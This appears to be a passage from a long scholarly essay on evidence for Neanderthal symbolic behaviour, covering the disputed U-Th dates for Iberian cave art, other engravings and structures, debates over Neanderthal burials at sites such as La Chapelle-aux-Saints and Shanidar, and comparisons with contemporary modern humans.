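*U-Th dating of carbonate crusts reveals Neandertal origin of Iberian cave art* (Hoffmann, Standish and colleagues, 2018) reports dates for 53 samples from 25 crusts and other carbonate formations. Three marks stood out, all in Spain. At La Pasiega in the north, a crust covers part of a red ladder-shaped sign. At Maltravieso in the west, crusts almost hide a hand stencil, made by spraying red pigment around a hand held against the wall. At Ardales in the south, red colour lies in the folds of stalagmite "curtains".

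The team scraped the crusts away in layers, and the inner layers were older than the outer ones, as expected. Ages in the table are in thousands of years. The minimum age is the inner layer's age minus its 95 percent uncertainty.

| Mark | Outer layer | Inner layer | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Pasiega, ladder-shaped sign | 51.6 ± 1.1 | 79.7 ± 14.9 | 64.8 |
| Maltravieso, hand stencil | 41.7 (+2.4, −2.3) | 70.1 (+3.8, −3.4) | 66.7 |
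| Ardales, red curtain | 47.1 ± 0.6 | 68.1 (+3.0, −2.6) | 65.5 |

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Neanderthals made these marks. They put the arrival of modern humans in Europe between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, at least 20,000 years after the marks were made. An earlier group of modern humans may have lived at Mandrin in the Rhône valley about 54,000 years ago, but that is still some 10,000 years after the marks. If the dates are right, Neanderthals are by far the most likely artists.

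Each of the three ages above 64,000 years comes from a single inner sample. The La Pasiega sample contained so much dirt that its age has an uncertainty of almost 15,000 years. But the cleaner middle layer of the same crust still gives a minimum age of 53,000 years, so critics have to explain the ages from the whole crust, not just from its dirtiest part.

### Paint, bare wall or a natural stain

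Aubert, Brumm and Huntley (2018), in *Early dates for ‘Neanderthal cave art’ may be wrong*, doubted that the crusts at La Pasiega and Maltravieso lay on top of the paint. Hoffmann's team had stopped scraping when the colour began to change, which they took as a sign that paint was near. Aubert's team objected that the change might instead mark the surface of the old wall. They had met this problem on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, where some small mineral knobs that seemed to cover cave paintings had flecks of paint on the outside, so the knobs were older than the paint.

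In *Response to Aubert et al.'s reply*, Hoffmann, Standish and colleagues said that they had seen pigment directly under every sample with a hand lens or portable microscope. They also enlarged the sampled patch at Maltravieso and found that the red under the crust continued into the exposed red of the stencil. That is a good answer for Maltravieso. La Pasiega was harder to photograph, and the team relied on the pigment under the crust matching the colour of the pigment beside it.

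Aubert's team suggested that the red colour at Ardales could have come from groundwater carrying iron oxides out of the rich deposits above the cave, or from someone with painted skin brushing against the stone. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the colour sits deep inside narrow furrows, where a passing shoulder would not reach. They counted at least 24 separate patches on one formation, each with a dense centre and a halo of fine spatter, the pattern experimenters get by blowing pigment at a wall. Iron in dripping water would have tinted the stone evenly.

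In 2021, Africa Pitarch Martí and colleagues reported that the pigment's texture and composition did not match the iron-rich deposits they had sampled inside the cave, so people had probably brought it from elsewhere. Its composition also varied between samples, as expected if people had returned to colour the formation at different times. These findings make it unlikely that the pigment at Ardales got there naturally, but they do not help date the crust.

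### Whether the uranium stayed in place

The objection that crusts can lose uranium, which makes them look older than they are, is harder to answer. White, Bosinski and colleagues (2020), in *Still no archaeological evidence that Neanderthals created Iberian cave art*, note that thin crusts in wet caves can lose uranium continuously or from time to time. Hoffmann's team had argued that loss was unlikely to affect every layer at once, so dates in the right order were a sign that a crust was sound. White's team replied that steady loss would preserve the order, because the inner layers have had longer to lose uranium and their dates would be too old by a larger amount.

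The uranium measurements from La Pasiega allow a rough check of whether uranium loss made the crust look too old. The outer layer contains 289 parts per billion, the middle one 216 and the inner one 178, so the layer that looks oldest has the least uranium. Loss could produce this pattern, but so could a change in the seeping water. If all three layers began with 289 parts per billion and the inner two recently lost the difference, the age of the innermost layer would fall from about 86,000 to about 46,000 years, before any correction for dirt. But the outer layer is about 52,500 years old by the same measure, and a crust cannot be younger on the inside than on the outside, so if loss is the explanation, the outer layer must have lost uranium too. It would have to have lost about 60 percent to be as young as similar signs elsewhere in Spain. At Maltravieso, by contrast, the inner sample contains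 more uranium than the surface.

White's team also compared the La Pasiega date with others from the cave. Of the 29 dated crusts they list, 28 are less than 23,000 years old, and the only older one is on the ladder-shaped sign. A crust on the other side of the same sign is only about 3,100 years old. The younger dates do not contradict the old one, since they are all minimum ages and the places where water drips change over time. For this reason Aubert's team, although critical of Hoffmann's, called the objection from scattered ages naive. Still, a single exception among 29 is a good reason to check whether something unusual happened to that crust, such as water removing uranium from it.

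The sign's style is another reason for doubt. It is a rectangle divided into three parts, and archaeologists have dated signs of this type to about 18,700 years ago at Altamira and 16,900 years ago at Las Chimeneas, which is in the same hill as La Pasiega. The rectangle contains incomplete animals, and the archaeologists who first described the panel, in 1913, thought the artist drew them before the frame. If they were right and the crust is as old as its dating suggests, Neanderthals drew animals too, which even Hoffmann's team does not suggest. The dated line may also be much older than the rest, and a later artist may have built the sign around it.

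White's team also points out that none of the more than 130 paintings with direct radiocarbon dates is older than 38,000 years. This argument is weaker, because radiocarbon dating needs carbon and so favours charcoal drawings. All the early art that Hoffmann's team lists is red, and the oldest red marks could not appear in a list of radiocarbon dates.

The best evidence that uranium loss happens in Spanish caves comes from Nerja, on the south coast. In studies published in 2020 and 2022, Edwige Pons-Branchu and colleagues dated thin crusts there with both uranium-thorium and radiocarbon. Some of the uranium-thorium ages were too old, which the team attributed to lost uranium. The problem is therefore real in that region, but the studies don't show that it affected the three disputed crusts. Dating those crusts with both methods would be a good test, because a crust that was really 20,000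 years old would still contain a measurable amount of carbon-14, while one that was 65,000 years old would contain almost none.

### How much rests on three samples

If even one of the three old dates is right, Neanderthals painted on cave walls. Suppose a sceptic thinks each date has a 70 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all three are wrong would be only 34 percent. But uranium loss could affect thin crusts in many damp caves. If it did, the dates would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would stay closer to 70 percent. The strength of the combined evidence therefore depends on how common uranium loss is, and nobody has measured that well.

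Others object that hardly any wall art is known from the 25,000 years after these dates. In *Response to Comment on “U-Th dating of carbonate crusts”* (2018), Hoffmann's team disputed this gap. By their dates, people made other red patches at Ardales between about 48,700 and 45,300 years ago and between 45,500 and 38,600 years ago, though these dates depend on the same method.

Some archaeologists had doubted that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian ornaments, because it seemed too great a coincidence that they should start making pendants just as modern humans arrived. If Neanderthals had already been painting for 20,000 years, there is no coincidence to explain. Hoffmann's team thought this settled who made the ornaments, but it only removes an argument against Neanderthal makers. Modern humans could still have made the pendants at the Grotte du Renne.

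Recent work has not settled who made the Spanish marks, as National Geographic's *The debate over who made the earliest cave art is heating up* (2026) also concludes. In 2025 Christopher Standish and colleagues published further uranium-thorium dates for hand stencils at Maltravieso, but these cannot resolve doubts about the dating method itself. Looking for the artists' DNA is more promising, because someone who sprays pigment from the mouth also sprays saliva, and some of it might survive in the paint. Scientific American's *Ancient cave paintings can harbor human DNA for millennia, scientists find* describes the first recovery of human DNA from ancient cave paintings. According to ScienceAlert, the researchers sampled 24 panels in 11 caves in Spain and Portugal. Alba Bossoms Mesa, who led the study, says that the team cannot connect the DNA to the making of the art, and visitors could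 have touched the walls at any time since. Riddle (2026), in *In painted caves, ancient human DNA clings to the walls*, reports that a refined method could help link paintings to their makers.

On balance, Ardales is the strongest of the three cases, because people almost certainly applied the colour and even the outer layer of the crust looks older than 46,000 years. Maltravieso is nearly as strong. La Pasiega is the weakest, and theories about Neanderthal minds should not depend on it.

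### Finger marks behind a bank of sediment

At La Roche-Cotard, a cave beside the Loire in western France, someone drew their fingers across the soft chalk walls to make groups of lines and dots. In a 2023 study, Jean-Claude Marquet and colleagues recorded the marks in three dimensions and compared them with experimental finger marks and with scratches left by animals. Some of the marks form organised panels, including a roughly triangular one.

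River mud and soil from the slope later buried the entrance. Marquet's team dated this sediment by luminescence. Buried sand grains slowly build up energy from natural radioactivity and lose it in daylight, so the amount stored shows how long ago a grain was last exposed to the sun. Fifty of these dates indicate that the cave closed about 57,000 years ago, with an uncertainty of 3,000 years. Hominides' *Des gravures de 75 000 ans attribuées à Néandertal à la Roche-Cotard* (2023) gives a range of 57,000 to 75,000 years for the marks. All the stone tools from inside the cave are Mousterian.

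This is better evidence of who made the marks than a single crust, because it combines many dates with a toolkit. Attributing the marks to Neanderthals still requires that nobody made them after quarrying reopened the cave in the nineteenth century, and that modern humans were absent before the entrance closed. Marquet's team is confident of the first. The youngest estimate for the closure, 54,000 years ago, coincides with modern humans' possible arrival at Mandrin, but that site is hundreds of kilometres away and there is no sign of them on the Loire so early.

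The marks are clearly deliberate, but much simpler than a painting. A child might run their fingers over soft chalk because it feels pleasant, without meaning anything by it. The arrangement into panels suggests more care than that, but it does not show that anyone else would have known how to read the marks.

### A crossed pattern and a carved toe bone

Excavators at Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar found a pattern of crossing lines cut into a bedrock ledge. Hominides' *Un signe gravé dans la grotte de Gorham* (2014) attributes it to a Neanderthal and raises the question of whether it was symbolic. Joaquín Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues, who published the find in 2014, reported that the lines lay under undisturbed sediment that contained Mousterian tools and was at least 39,000 years old.

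To estimate the work involved, the team cut similar rock with stone points and needed between about 190 and 320 strokes to copy the whole pattern. When they cut meat and skin on the rock, the tool wandered and left scattered, shallow lines, which rules out butchery as an explanation. The maker repeatedly kept the tool in the same grooves, so the pattern was made deliberately.

The engraving is at least 39,000 years old, but that minimum is too close to when Neanderthals disappeared to show that they made it. Attributing it to them also depends on the tools in the layer covering it and on modern humans not having reached Gibraltar before it was made. White's team describes the engraving only as possibly Mousterian. Neanderthals are still the most likely makers, because nothing in the overlying layer suggests that anyone else made it.

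The carved bone from Einhornhöhle, a cave in Germany's Harz mountains, is easier to date because bone contains carbon. Dirk Leder and colleagues reported in 2021 that the bone, from the toe of a giant deer, was carved with deep lines that form stacked chevrons. Radiocarbon dating showed that it is at least 51,000 years old. The cuts are too deep and regular for butchery, and a deer's toe has little meat. The team carved cattle bones for comparison and found that the work probably took about an hour and a half and was easier if the bone was first softened by boiling.

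Modern humans had reached Ranis, elsewhere in central Germany, by about 47,500 years ago, so the carver is unlikely to have copied them unless they arrived earlier than current evidence shows. The bone is therefore good evidence that a Neanderthal planned a pattern and carved it patiently. It also counts against the idea that Neanderthals made marks only by accident or while doing something else. But archaeologists know of only one such bone and cannot tell whether anyone else used the same pattern.

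### Rings of broken stalagmites

The structures in Bruniquel Cave in south-western France are much older than any of these marks. They lie 336 metres from the entrance, far deeper than daylight reaches. Jacques Jaubert and colleagues reported in 2016 that people had broken off stalagmites and laid around 400 pieces, weighing about two tonnes in all, into two rings and several heaps. The larger ring measures 6.7 by 4.5 metres. Some pieces are red, black or cracked from fire.

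Hoffmann and colleagues give the age as 176,500 years, plus or minus 2,100. Like the Spanish dates, this one comes from uranium and thorium, but it is much more secure. New stalagmites had grown on top of the broken pieces, so Jaubert's team could date the last growth before the break and the first growth after it. Dense stalagmites also lose uranium less easily than a thin film on a wall. No tools or human bones lay beside the rings, so the attribution depends on the fact that only Neanderthals and their immediate forebears are known from western Europe at that time.

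Cave bears dig hollows and knock over stalagmites, but they do not stack the pieces in rings or light fires on them, as someone did at Bruniquel. The builders had to bring light, keep it burning, choose pieces and move them into place. One person could have done this over many visits, but a group is more likely, and a group would have needed some way to agree on what to build. The site is some of the best early evidence for planning and cooperation, which is relevant to the theory that Neanderthals had a smaller working memory than modern humans.

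Nobody knows what the Bruniquel rings were for. A Cambridge University Press publication includes the cave among the "ritual spaces" that Neanderthals created, but the evidence for ritual is mainly that no practical purpose is obvious. Neanderthals may have sheltered there, though few would choose to live so far from daylight. No similar structure is known from another cave, so there is no sign of a shared tradition.

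### Hand stencils and animals in Sulawesi

In January 2026 Adhi Agus Oktaviana, Maxime Aubert and colleagues announced that a hand stencil on Muna, an island off south-eastern Sulawesi, was at least 67,800 years old. That minimum is 1,100 years more than the one for the stencil at Maltravieso, but either stencil could be older. The fingers of the Muna stencil look unusually narrow and pointed, apparently because the artist reshaped them on purpose.

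Aubert had been the main critic of the sampling in Spain. In Sulawesi his teams usually cut through the crust to the paint and the wall beneath, which answers the objection that the crust might be older than the paint. It does not answer the objection that the crust might have lost uranium, which applies to thin crusts in a wet tropical cave at least as much as to those in Spain. Expecting modern humans to make art is not enough reason to accept the Sulawesi stencil and reject the Spanish one.

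It is also uncertain who made the Muna stencil in Sulawesi, because no human bones of that age are known from the island. The ancestors of people outside Africa today met Neanderthals roughly 50,000 years ago, after the stencil was made, so its maker may have belonged to an earlier migration of modern humans that left few descendants, or to another kind of human, such as the Denisovans. Most researchers think a modern human is more likely, partly because later art on Sulawesi continues in a similar style.

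The contrast with Neanderthals becomes clear in pictures. In 2024 Oktaviana's team dated a painting of a wild pig with three human-like figures, at Leang Karampuang on Sulawesi, to at least 51,200 years ago. In Europe, carved and painted animals appeared around 40,000 years ago and soon became common. Apart from the disputed animals at La Pasiega, nobody has found a convincing picture by a Neanderthal. Modern humans also left no known pictures for most of their existence. But for at least 10,000 years, modern humans in Indonesia were drawing recognisable animals while Neanderthals in Europe, as far as anyone knows, were not. Neanderthals' smaller numbers and sparser contacts could explain part of this difference in performance.

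### Marks without images

A stranger can recognise a picture of a pig tens of thousands of years after it was made, but a row of lines does not depict anything recognisable. Any meaning the lines had depended entirely on what their makers agreed, and they may have had no meaning at all. A zigzag on a freshwater shell from Trinil in Java is more than 400,000 years old and probably the work of *Homo erectus*, a much earlier human. If careful lines were enough to prove symbolic thought, archaeologists would have to attribute it to *Homo erectus* too, and it would no longer distinguish modern humans from other humans.

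Hoffmann's team makes a stronger claim for hand stencils. Making one deliberately requires a light source, prepared pigment and a chosen spot, so nobody does it by accident, and in some caves the stencils seem to follow natural features of the rock. The team finds it hard to see them as anything but "meaningful symbols placed in meaningful places". The evidence for planning is good, but it does not establish the meaning. A stencil could be a badge, a prayer or a record of a visit, or someone may have made it simply because the outline of a hand is striking to look at.

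As with beads, repetition would be better evidence of a convention. At Diepkloof in South Africa, excavators have found hundreds of pieces of ostrich eggshell, about 60,000 years old, engraved with a small set of recurring patterns. The patterns are not pictures, but they look like the work of people who followed shared rules. Nothing comparable is known from Neanderthals, whose crossed lines, chevrons and rings each come from a single site. Tattersall, who doubts that Neanderthals thought in symbols, can therefore accept almost every find from these caves as deliberate without changing his view.

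Maltravieso has about 60 hand stencils, and others occur in many caves in Spain and France, often underneath all the other paintings. Hoffmann's team expects that some of these will prove to be Neanderthal work. If stencils in several caves were dated to more than 60,000 years ago, and a second method confirmed the dates, this would show that many Neanderthals shared the custom of making them, and Tattersall's position would be much harder to defend.

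## Burials

Tattersall doubts that Neanderthals thought in symbols but accepts that they buried their dead, which other archaeologists dispute. The argument goes back to 1908, when three priests found the skeleton that Boule later reconstructed with a slouch. It lay in a hollow in a cave floor at La Chapelle-aux-Saints, and the priests thought the hollow was a grave.

Calling such a find a burial can mean up to three separate things:

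- Someone placed the body in a pit dug for it. The best evidence is a pit with clear edges and a filling unlike the sediment around and above it. Bones that are still joined and unweathered show that something covered the body before it fell apart or scavengers reached it.
- Someone put goods in the grave. The objects must have gone in with the body, and they must stand out from the stone tools and animal bones that litter most inhabited caves.
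- The act had a meaning beyond disposal. A corpse smells and attracts hyenas, so people have practical reasons to cover one, and they may also do it out of affection. Evidence of meaning would be a repeated custom, such as the same posture, place or kind of gift in grave after grave.

### Gargett's challenge

Most archaeologists accepted that Neanderthals dug graves until 1989, when Robert Gargett reviewed six of the best-known sites and argued that natural processes could explain the skeletons equally well. In *Middle Palaeolithic burial is not a dead issue* (1999), he answered his critics and extended the argument to five later excavations, including one of early modern humans at Qafzeh in Israel.

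Gargett thinks the case for burial usually depends on finding a skeleton with its bones still joined, which people assume could not have survived unless someone covered the body. But natural processes in a cave can also cover a body quickly. A metre of sediment that formed over 10,000 years built up by an average of one millimetre every ten years, far too slowly to protect a corpse. But if 90 percent of it arrived in the first ten years, it built up by nine centimetres a year in that decade. Part of the ceiling may also collapse and bury someone at once.

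Hollows fill with sediment sooner than the floor around them, so a body in a hollow is more likely to be preserved. A hollow need not be a grave, since dripping water can wear one a metre across, bears dig them, and people scrape them out to sleep in. To identify a grave, Gargett therefore wants to see a layer of sediment inside the hollow that is distinct from the sediment around and above it. He knew of no supposed Neanderthal burial pit that had such a layer.

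He is equally strict about posture and grave goods as evidence of burial. Bent legs, which archaeologists have often taken as a sign that someone arranged the body, can also result from dying asleep. When sea ice crushed an Inuit house and killed the people sleeping inside, their bodies were as tightly bent as any Neanderthal's. An animal bone beside a skeleton may be there only because the cave floor was full of animal bones.

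Anna Belfer-Cohen and Erella Hovers objected in 1992 that, by these standards, burial would remain unproven even among the Natufians, who lived in the Levant at the end of the Ice Age. Gargett replies that Upper Palaeolithic graves have features that nature does not produce, such as fully stretched or tightly folded bodies and plentiful goods. But he concedes that even in modern cemeteries a separate layer is not always visible. A hole refilled with the same earth leaves little for an archaeologist to see. So although passing Gargett's test is good evidence of a grave, failing it is only weak evidence that there was none.

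João Zilhão (2015), in *Lower and Middle Palaeolithic Mortuary Behaviours and the Origins of Ritual Burial*, raises a better objection, which he credits to the French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan. If natural processes preserved these skeletons, they should also have preserved whole skeletons of foxes, wolves and hyenas in the same layers, and whole human skeletons in older layers. Gargett suggests that earlier people spent little time in caves. That may explain the missing older human skeletons, but not the missing animal skeletons, because foxes and hyenas used caves throughout.

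Nobody knows how often natural processes alone preserve a whole skeleton. Of the 23 Neanderthals at Kebara Cave in Israel, only about one in ten was reasonably intact. Gargett points out that if nobody at Kebara buried the dead, natural processes preserved about one in ten. If people buried the intact ones, the natural rate there could be close to zero.

### The hollow at La Chapelle-aux-Saints

The hollow at La Chapelle-aux-Saints measures about 1.5 by 1 metres and is 30 to 40 centimetres deep. Zilhão describes it as roughly rectangular, with straight walls and a flat bottom. Gargett objected that the priests' drawing shows the same deposit filling the hollow and covering the rest of the cave floor to a depth of half a metre. He thinks it unlikely that people laid the man in an oversized pit and covered him with this extensive deposit. A second, smaller hollow near the entrance held no body,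 and he suspects that water dissolved both hollows out of the rock.

A French team went back to the site and dug there for 12 years. Rendu, Beauval and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence supporting an intentional Neandertal burial at La Chapelle-aux-Saints*, concluded that people had made the pit and covered the body quickly. According to Live Science's *Neanderthals May Have Intentionally Buried Their Dead*, the team found no tool marks, but its geological analysis suggested that the pit was not a natural feature of the cave floor. The man's bones had few cracks and no signs of weathering or disturbance by animals, unlike the bison and reindeer bones from the site.

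The difference between the bones is good evidence that something covered the man soon after death. It is weaker evidence that people covered him, because a natural hollow would also have protected his bones better than the open floor protected the bison's. The case for burial therefore depends mainly on whether people made the hollow.

Dibble, Aldeias and colleagues (2015), in *A critical look at evidence from La Chapelle-aux-Saints supporting an intentional Neandertal burial*, argued that each piece of evidence either failed to meet the criteria for a burial or fitted other explanations equally well. They called the case "ambiguous, at best". In *Let the dead speak*, Rendu, Beauval and colleagues (2016) answered with new data from the site, accused their critics of misreading the priests' reports, and argued that the natural explanations do not work together.

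Burial is the more likely explanation at La Chapelle because it accounts for the hollow, the body in it and the rapid covering together. Each of these may have a plausible natural cause, but without a burial, three separate causes would have had to affect the same body. The lack of tool marks still leaves real doubt. The skeleton is about 50,000 years old, so the man probably died before modern humans settled in the region.

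### Two children from the Dordogne

Natural explanations have held up better at Roc de Marsal, a small cave in south-western France where Jean Lafille found the skeleton of a child of about three in 1961. The skeleton lay in a hollow in the bedrock, about 90 by 70 centimetres, which archaeologists long accepted as a grave. In 2003 the geologist Isabelle Couchoud pointed out that the cave has similar hollows, all of which could be natural. Sandgathe and Dibble reported in *The Roc de Marsal Neandertal child* that new excavations cast serious doubt on the burial. Sandgathe's team suggested that the child might have died in winter and stayed frozen until sediment covered the body.

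A natural pit does not rule out a burial, because Neanderthals could have laid the child in it and covered the body. Sandgathe's team thought this unlikely, partly because the left lower leg and both feet seemed to be missing, which suggested that scavengers had reached a body that nobody had fully covered. But *New postcranial remains from the Roc de Marsal Neandertal child* (Gómez-Olivencia and García-Martínez, 2019) notes that a 1992 monograph had listed a left shin bone and several left foot bones. Thieves had also taken part of the skeleton while the excavators were away. Alain Turq, who co-directed the new excavations, disagrees with some of his colleagues' conclusions. The evidence from Roc de Marsal now fits either a burial or an unburied body, so it does not show that Neanderthals dug graves.

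At La Ferrassie, a rock shelter in the same region, reanalysis had the opposite result. Henri Delporte's excavations had uncovered a two-year-old there in 1970 and 1973, but nobody had fully studied the records. Balzeau, Turq and colleagues (2020), in *Pluridisciplinary evidence for burial for the La Ferrassie 8 Neandertal child*, went through the field notebooks, examined more than 4,600 bone fragments and dug beside the original spot. They found four reasons to think that someone had dug a pit:

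- The layer around the child contained almost no other finds, but there were bones and stone tools close to the skeleton.
- The remains sloped down to the west, with the head about 30 centimetres higher than the pelvis. The layer itself does not slope that way.
- The surrounding sediment is about 60,000 years old or a little more, while the animal bones beside the child are only about 45,000 to 39,000 years old. They are no older than bones from the layer above, as one would expect if someone had dug down from a later surface.
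- Some of the animal bones have tooth marks, cuts or burns. The child's bones have none, and they are well preserved although a small child's bones are fragile.

A natural gully that filled up later could also leave young bones at the level of old sediment, but the team found no natural process that fitted the evidence. Delporte's excavators never saw the edges of a pit. Balzeau and colleagues think this is because the filling was so similar to the earth around it. If so, a real grave failed Gargett's test. A bigger problem for the burial claim is that the arms and legs are missing apart from four finger bones, and the remains extend over 120 centimetres, too far for the head and trunk of a two-year-old. Earlier digging beside the spot may have removed the limbs, or people may have buried only part of the body.

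A bone that probably belongs to the child is between 41,700 and 40,800 years old. Modern humans had reached Europe by then, so this burial alone cannot show that Neanderthals invented the custom.

### Goods, flowers and a crowded corner at Shanidar

The best-known claim of Neanderthal grave goods comes from Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. In 1960 Ralph Solecki's team found the remains of a Neanderthal man, Shanidar 4, and Arlette Leroi-Gourhan later identified clumps of flower pollen in soil from near him. Solecki, who called Neanderthals "the first flower people", concluded that mourners had laid the man on flowers.

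Gargett points out that the pollen samples came only from "about the same level" as the skeleton, and nobody had shown that the pollen went in with the body. In 1999 Jeffrey Sommer proposed that burrowing rodents called jirds, which store flower heads, had carried it in. Chris Hunt and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2023 and noticed that some clumps mixed pollen from several kinds of plant, which is hard to explain if people had laid down whole flowers. Ground-nesting bees collect mixed pollen like this, and the team thought they were the more likely source.

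The bodies are much better evidence than the flowers. New excavations beside Shanidar 4 uncovered the upper body of another adult, Shanidar Z, which Emma Pomeroy and colleagues described in 2020. The bones were still joined, and thin slices of the sediment, viewed under a microscope, indicated that someone had dug a shallow hollow for the body.

*Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* (Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a third adult, Shanidar A, about 15 centimetres below. There is no sign that anyone dug a hollow for this one. The body lay in a dry water channel, where sediment from shallow water soon covered part of it. A flash flood later washed away most of the skeleton.

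At least four adults and a baby lay behind a large fallen boulder, in a space 1.5 metres long, 1 metre wide and 1 metre deep. They died between about 75,000 and 70,000 years ago. Pomeroy and colleagues reject the idea that a group huddled there and froze to death, because sediment separates some of the bodies, later bodies disturbed earlier ones, and the climate was mild. None of the human bones show signs of scavenging.

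The number of bodies helps distinguish deliberate placement from accident, as Zilhão explains with a Neanderthal skeleton found deep inside a cave at Altamura in Italy. One man may have fallen down a shaft and lost his way in the dark, but an accident would be a very poor explanation for a dozen people in the same recess. The five Neanderthals found in one corner of Shanidar Cave are a similar but weaker case, because Neanderthals used that cave anyway and bones behind a boulder are more likely to survive. Together with the dug hollow under Shanidar Z, this cluster is still probably the best evidence that Neanderthals deliberately placed their dead.

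Pomeroy and colleagues also think the spot had a specific meaning. They estimate that people returned to it within living memory of the earlier deaths, which suggests a custom. But people could also have returned because a sheltered corner with soft earth was a convenient place to put a body.

A slab at La Ferrassie is harder to explain as convenience. According to Zilhão, it covered the pit of another child, aged three to five, and had small cup-shaped marks on its underside. He questions whether any natural process could have made the marks and then dropped that one slab face down on a grave. If the description is accurate, this is some of the best evidence that a Neanderthal grave had meaning. But archaeologists excavated the grave in the early twentieth century, so nobody can now check how the slab lay.

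### Skhul and Qafzeh

The best-known early modern human graves, at Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, are roughly 120,000 to 90,000 years old. Excavators have since found burials of similar age at nearby Tinshemet Cave. In 2024, Ella Been and Omry Barzilai compared 15 early modern human burials in western Asia with 17 Neanderthal burials. So there is no sign that modern humans buried their dead more often than Neanderthals in the region where both lived, although modern humans left far more beads there.

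Been and Barzilai found that Neanderthals usually buried their dead inside caves and in varied postures, while modern humans mostly used cave entrances and rock shelters and laid the body with the legs bent. The modern humans' more uniform posture could reflect a stricter custom. But Gargett warns that archaeologists use the word "flexed" for almost any position, from that of the modern human Qafzeh 9, who lay nearly straight, to that of the Neanderthal Amud 1, who was curled up almost like a fetus.

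The evidence for grave goods is somewhat better for modern humans than for Neanderthals. One man at Skhul lay with the jaw of a wild boar in his arms, and an adolescent at Qafzeh had a large pair of deer antlers across the chest. The nearest Neanderthal parallel is a baby at Amud Cave in Israel with the upper jaw of a red deer against its hip. Either jaw could be food waste, but the antlers are harder to explain that way. Qafzeh also had ochre and pierced shells, though not clearly in the graves. The difference is real but depends on very few graves, and Gargett doubts that anyone buried the people at Qafzeh. A sceptic who rejects the Neanderthal graves because their pits are unclear has to apply the same test to modern human graves.

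Zilhão notes that burial appears about 100,000 years ago in both Neanderthals and modern humans. One group may have learned it from the other, or both may have started burying their dead for similar social reasons. In either case, burial is poor evidence for an ability that only modern humans had.

Deliberately placing the dead may not require much intelligence either. Some researchers think that *Homo naledi*, a southern African human with a brain little more than a third the size of a living person's, carried its dead deep into a cave. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* defends a version of this idea but acknowledges substantial criticism, including doubts about whether whole bodies entered the chamber and whether anyone had light there. If the idea is right, this behavior does not require a brain as large as a Neanderthal's.

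### Care for the injured

Shanidar also provides the most famous evidence that Neanderthals looked after one another. Shanidar 1, a man who probably lived into his forties, survived a blow that crushed the left side of his face and probably blinded that eye. His right arm was withered and ended near the elbow, and he walked with a limp. These injuries had healed long before he died. Erik Trinkaus and Sébastien Villotte argued in 2017 that bony growths in his ear canals had also left him nearly deaf.

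Shanidar A had also survived a serious injury that split one of the lower front teeth lengthwise. Tartar later grew over the broken surface, so he or she lived for some time afterwards. The team thinks this person may have needed help with eating. A second injury, probably fatal, left a round hole about 15 millimetres wide through the left shoulder blade, most likely from a wooden spear that entered through the chest. The injury could have been a hunting accident or an attack.

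The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler warned in 1991 against inferring too much from healed bones. Disabled people often do useful work, and monkeys and apes sometimes live for years after losing a hand, so surviving an injury does not show that an individual was supported by others. A person with a broken tooth might need only softer food. Shanidar 1 is stronger evidence of care, because a half-blind man with one working arm and a bad leg would have struggled to hunt or escape from predators alone. Others almost certainly shared food with him and waited for him when they moved.

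Care for the injured is good evidence of lasting attachments and cooperation, but much weaker evidence of planning, memory or language. People can feed a hurt relative without medical knowledge. The habit may also be far older than Neanderthals. At Dmanisi in Georgia, an early human about 1.8 million years ago lived for years after losing all but one of his teeth. If others helped him, Neanderthals and modern humans could both have inherited the tendency from earlier ancestors.

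## What the two groups left behind when compared at the same dates

A talon or a spear can show what some Neanderthals could do, but not whether modern humans of the time did more. Archaeologists have to compare the two groups' whole records to find that out, and the result depends heavily on which modern humans they choose.

Comparing Neanderthals with modern humans who lived at the same time, most of them in Africa, is fairer than comparing them with later people. Popular accounts often use the people who painted Lascaux in France about 20,000 years ago, some 20,000 years after the last Neanderthals. Those painters had inherited what people had learned in between. The same reasoning would suggest that living people have better brains than the painters, who had no farms or metal. A fairer comparison also needs secure evidence of who made the objects and the same standard of proof for both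 groups. Even then, archaeologists have dug far more intensively in Europe than in Africa, so they have had more chances to find rare Neanderthal objects.

### A review of eleven explanations

In *Neandertal Demise*, Villa and Roebroeks (2014) compared Neanderthals with modern humans in Africa and south-western Asia between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, and excluded later evidence. They tested eleven published explanations for the disappearance of Neanderthals. In nine of these, modern humans had some advantage: full language and symbols, inventiveness, more efficient hunting, better weapons, a broader diet, traps and snares, larger social networks, larger populations, or more complex glues. The other two explanations are a cold spell and the eruption of Mount Toba in Sumatra.

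Villa and Roebroeks collected dates that complicate the case that modern humans were more inventive than Neanderthals. That case relied on two South African toolkits: the Still Bay, known for its leaf-shaped points, and the Howiesons Poort, known for its small blades with one blunted edge. Each seemed to have lasted less than 10,000 years, while Neanderthals had supposedly made the same tools for 200,000 years. Ages in the table are in thousands of years.

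| Toolkit | Region | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howiesons Poort, at Sibudu | South Africa | 64.7 | 61.7 | 3 |
| Howiesons Poort, at Diepkloof | South Africa | 105 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Post-Howiesons Poort, at Sibudu | South Africa | 58.5 | 38.6 | 20 |
| Mousterian of Acheulian Tradition | South-western France | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Quina Mousterian | South-western France | 73 | 40 | 33 |
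| *Keilmessergruppen* | Central Europe | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The Howiesons Poort lasted about a tenth as long as any of the three Neanderthal toolkits if the dates from the African site of Sibudu are typical, but longer than all three if those from Diepkloof, also in Africa, are. In either case, the toolkit that followed lacked the small blunted blades and lasted about 20,000 years, so a burst of invention did not lead to steady progress.

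Wynn and Coolidge argued that making complex glues in South Africa about 70,000 years ago required abstract reasoning. Experiments suggest that people there mixed plant gum, beeswax and ochre and dried the mixture carefully by a fire. Villa and Roebroeks replied that Neanderthals had been making birch tar since about 200,000 years ago. The later discovery that tar can form on a stone beside burning bark weakens this reply, but the tar still refutes the claim that Neanderthals used only natural glues.

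Villa and Roebroeks found no significant difference between the two records in how far stone had travelled from its source. Other archaeologists had inferred larger social networks from stone that travelled far, but Villa and Roebroeks pointed out that it is almost impossible to tell whether a stone arrived through exchange or was carried by the person who collected it. Several Neanderthal sites had separate areas for different tasks. Some researchers had treated plant bedding at Sibudu as a sign of modern behaviour, but great apes also learn to build beds.

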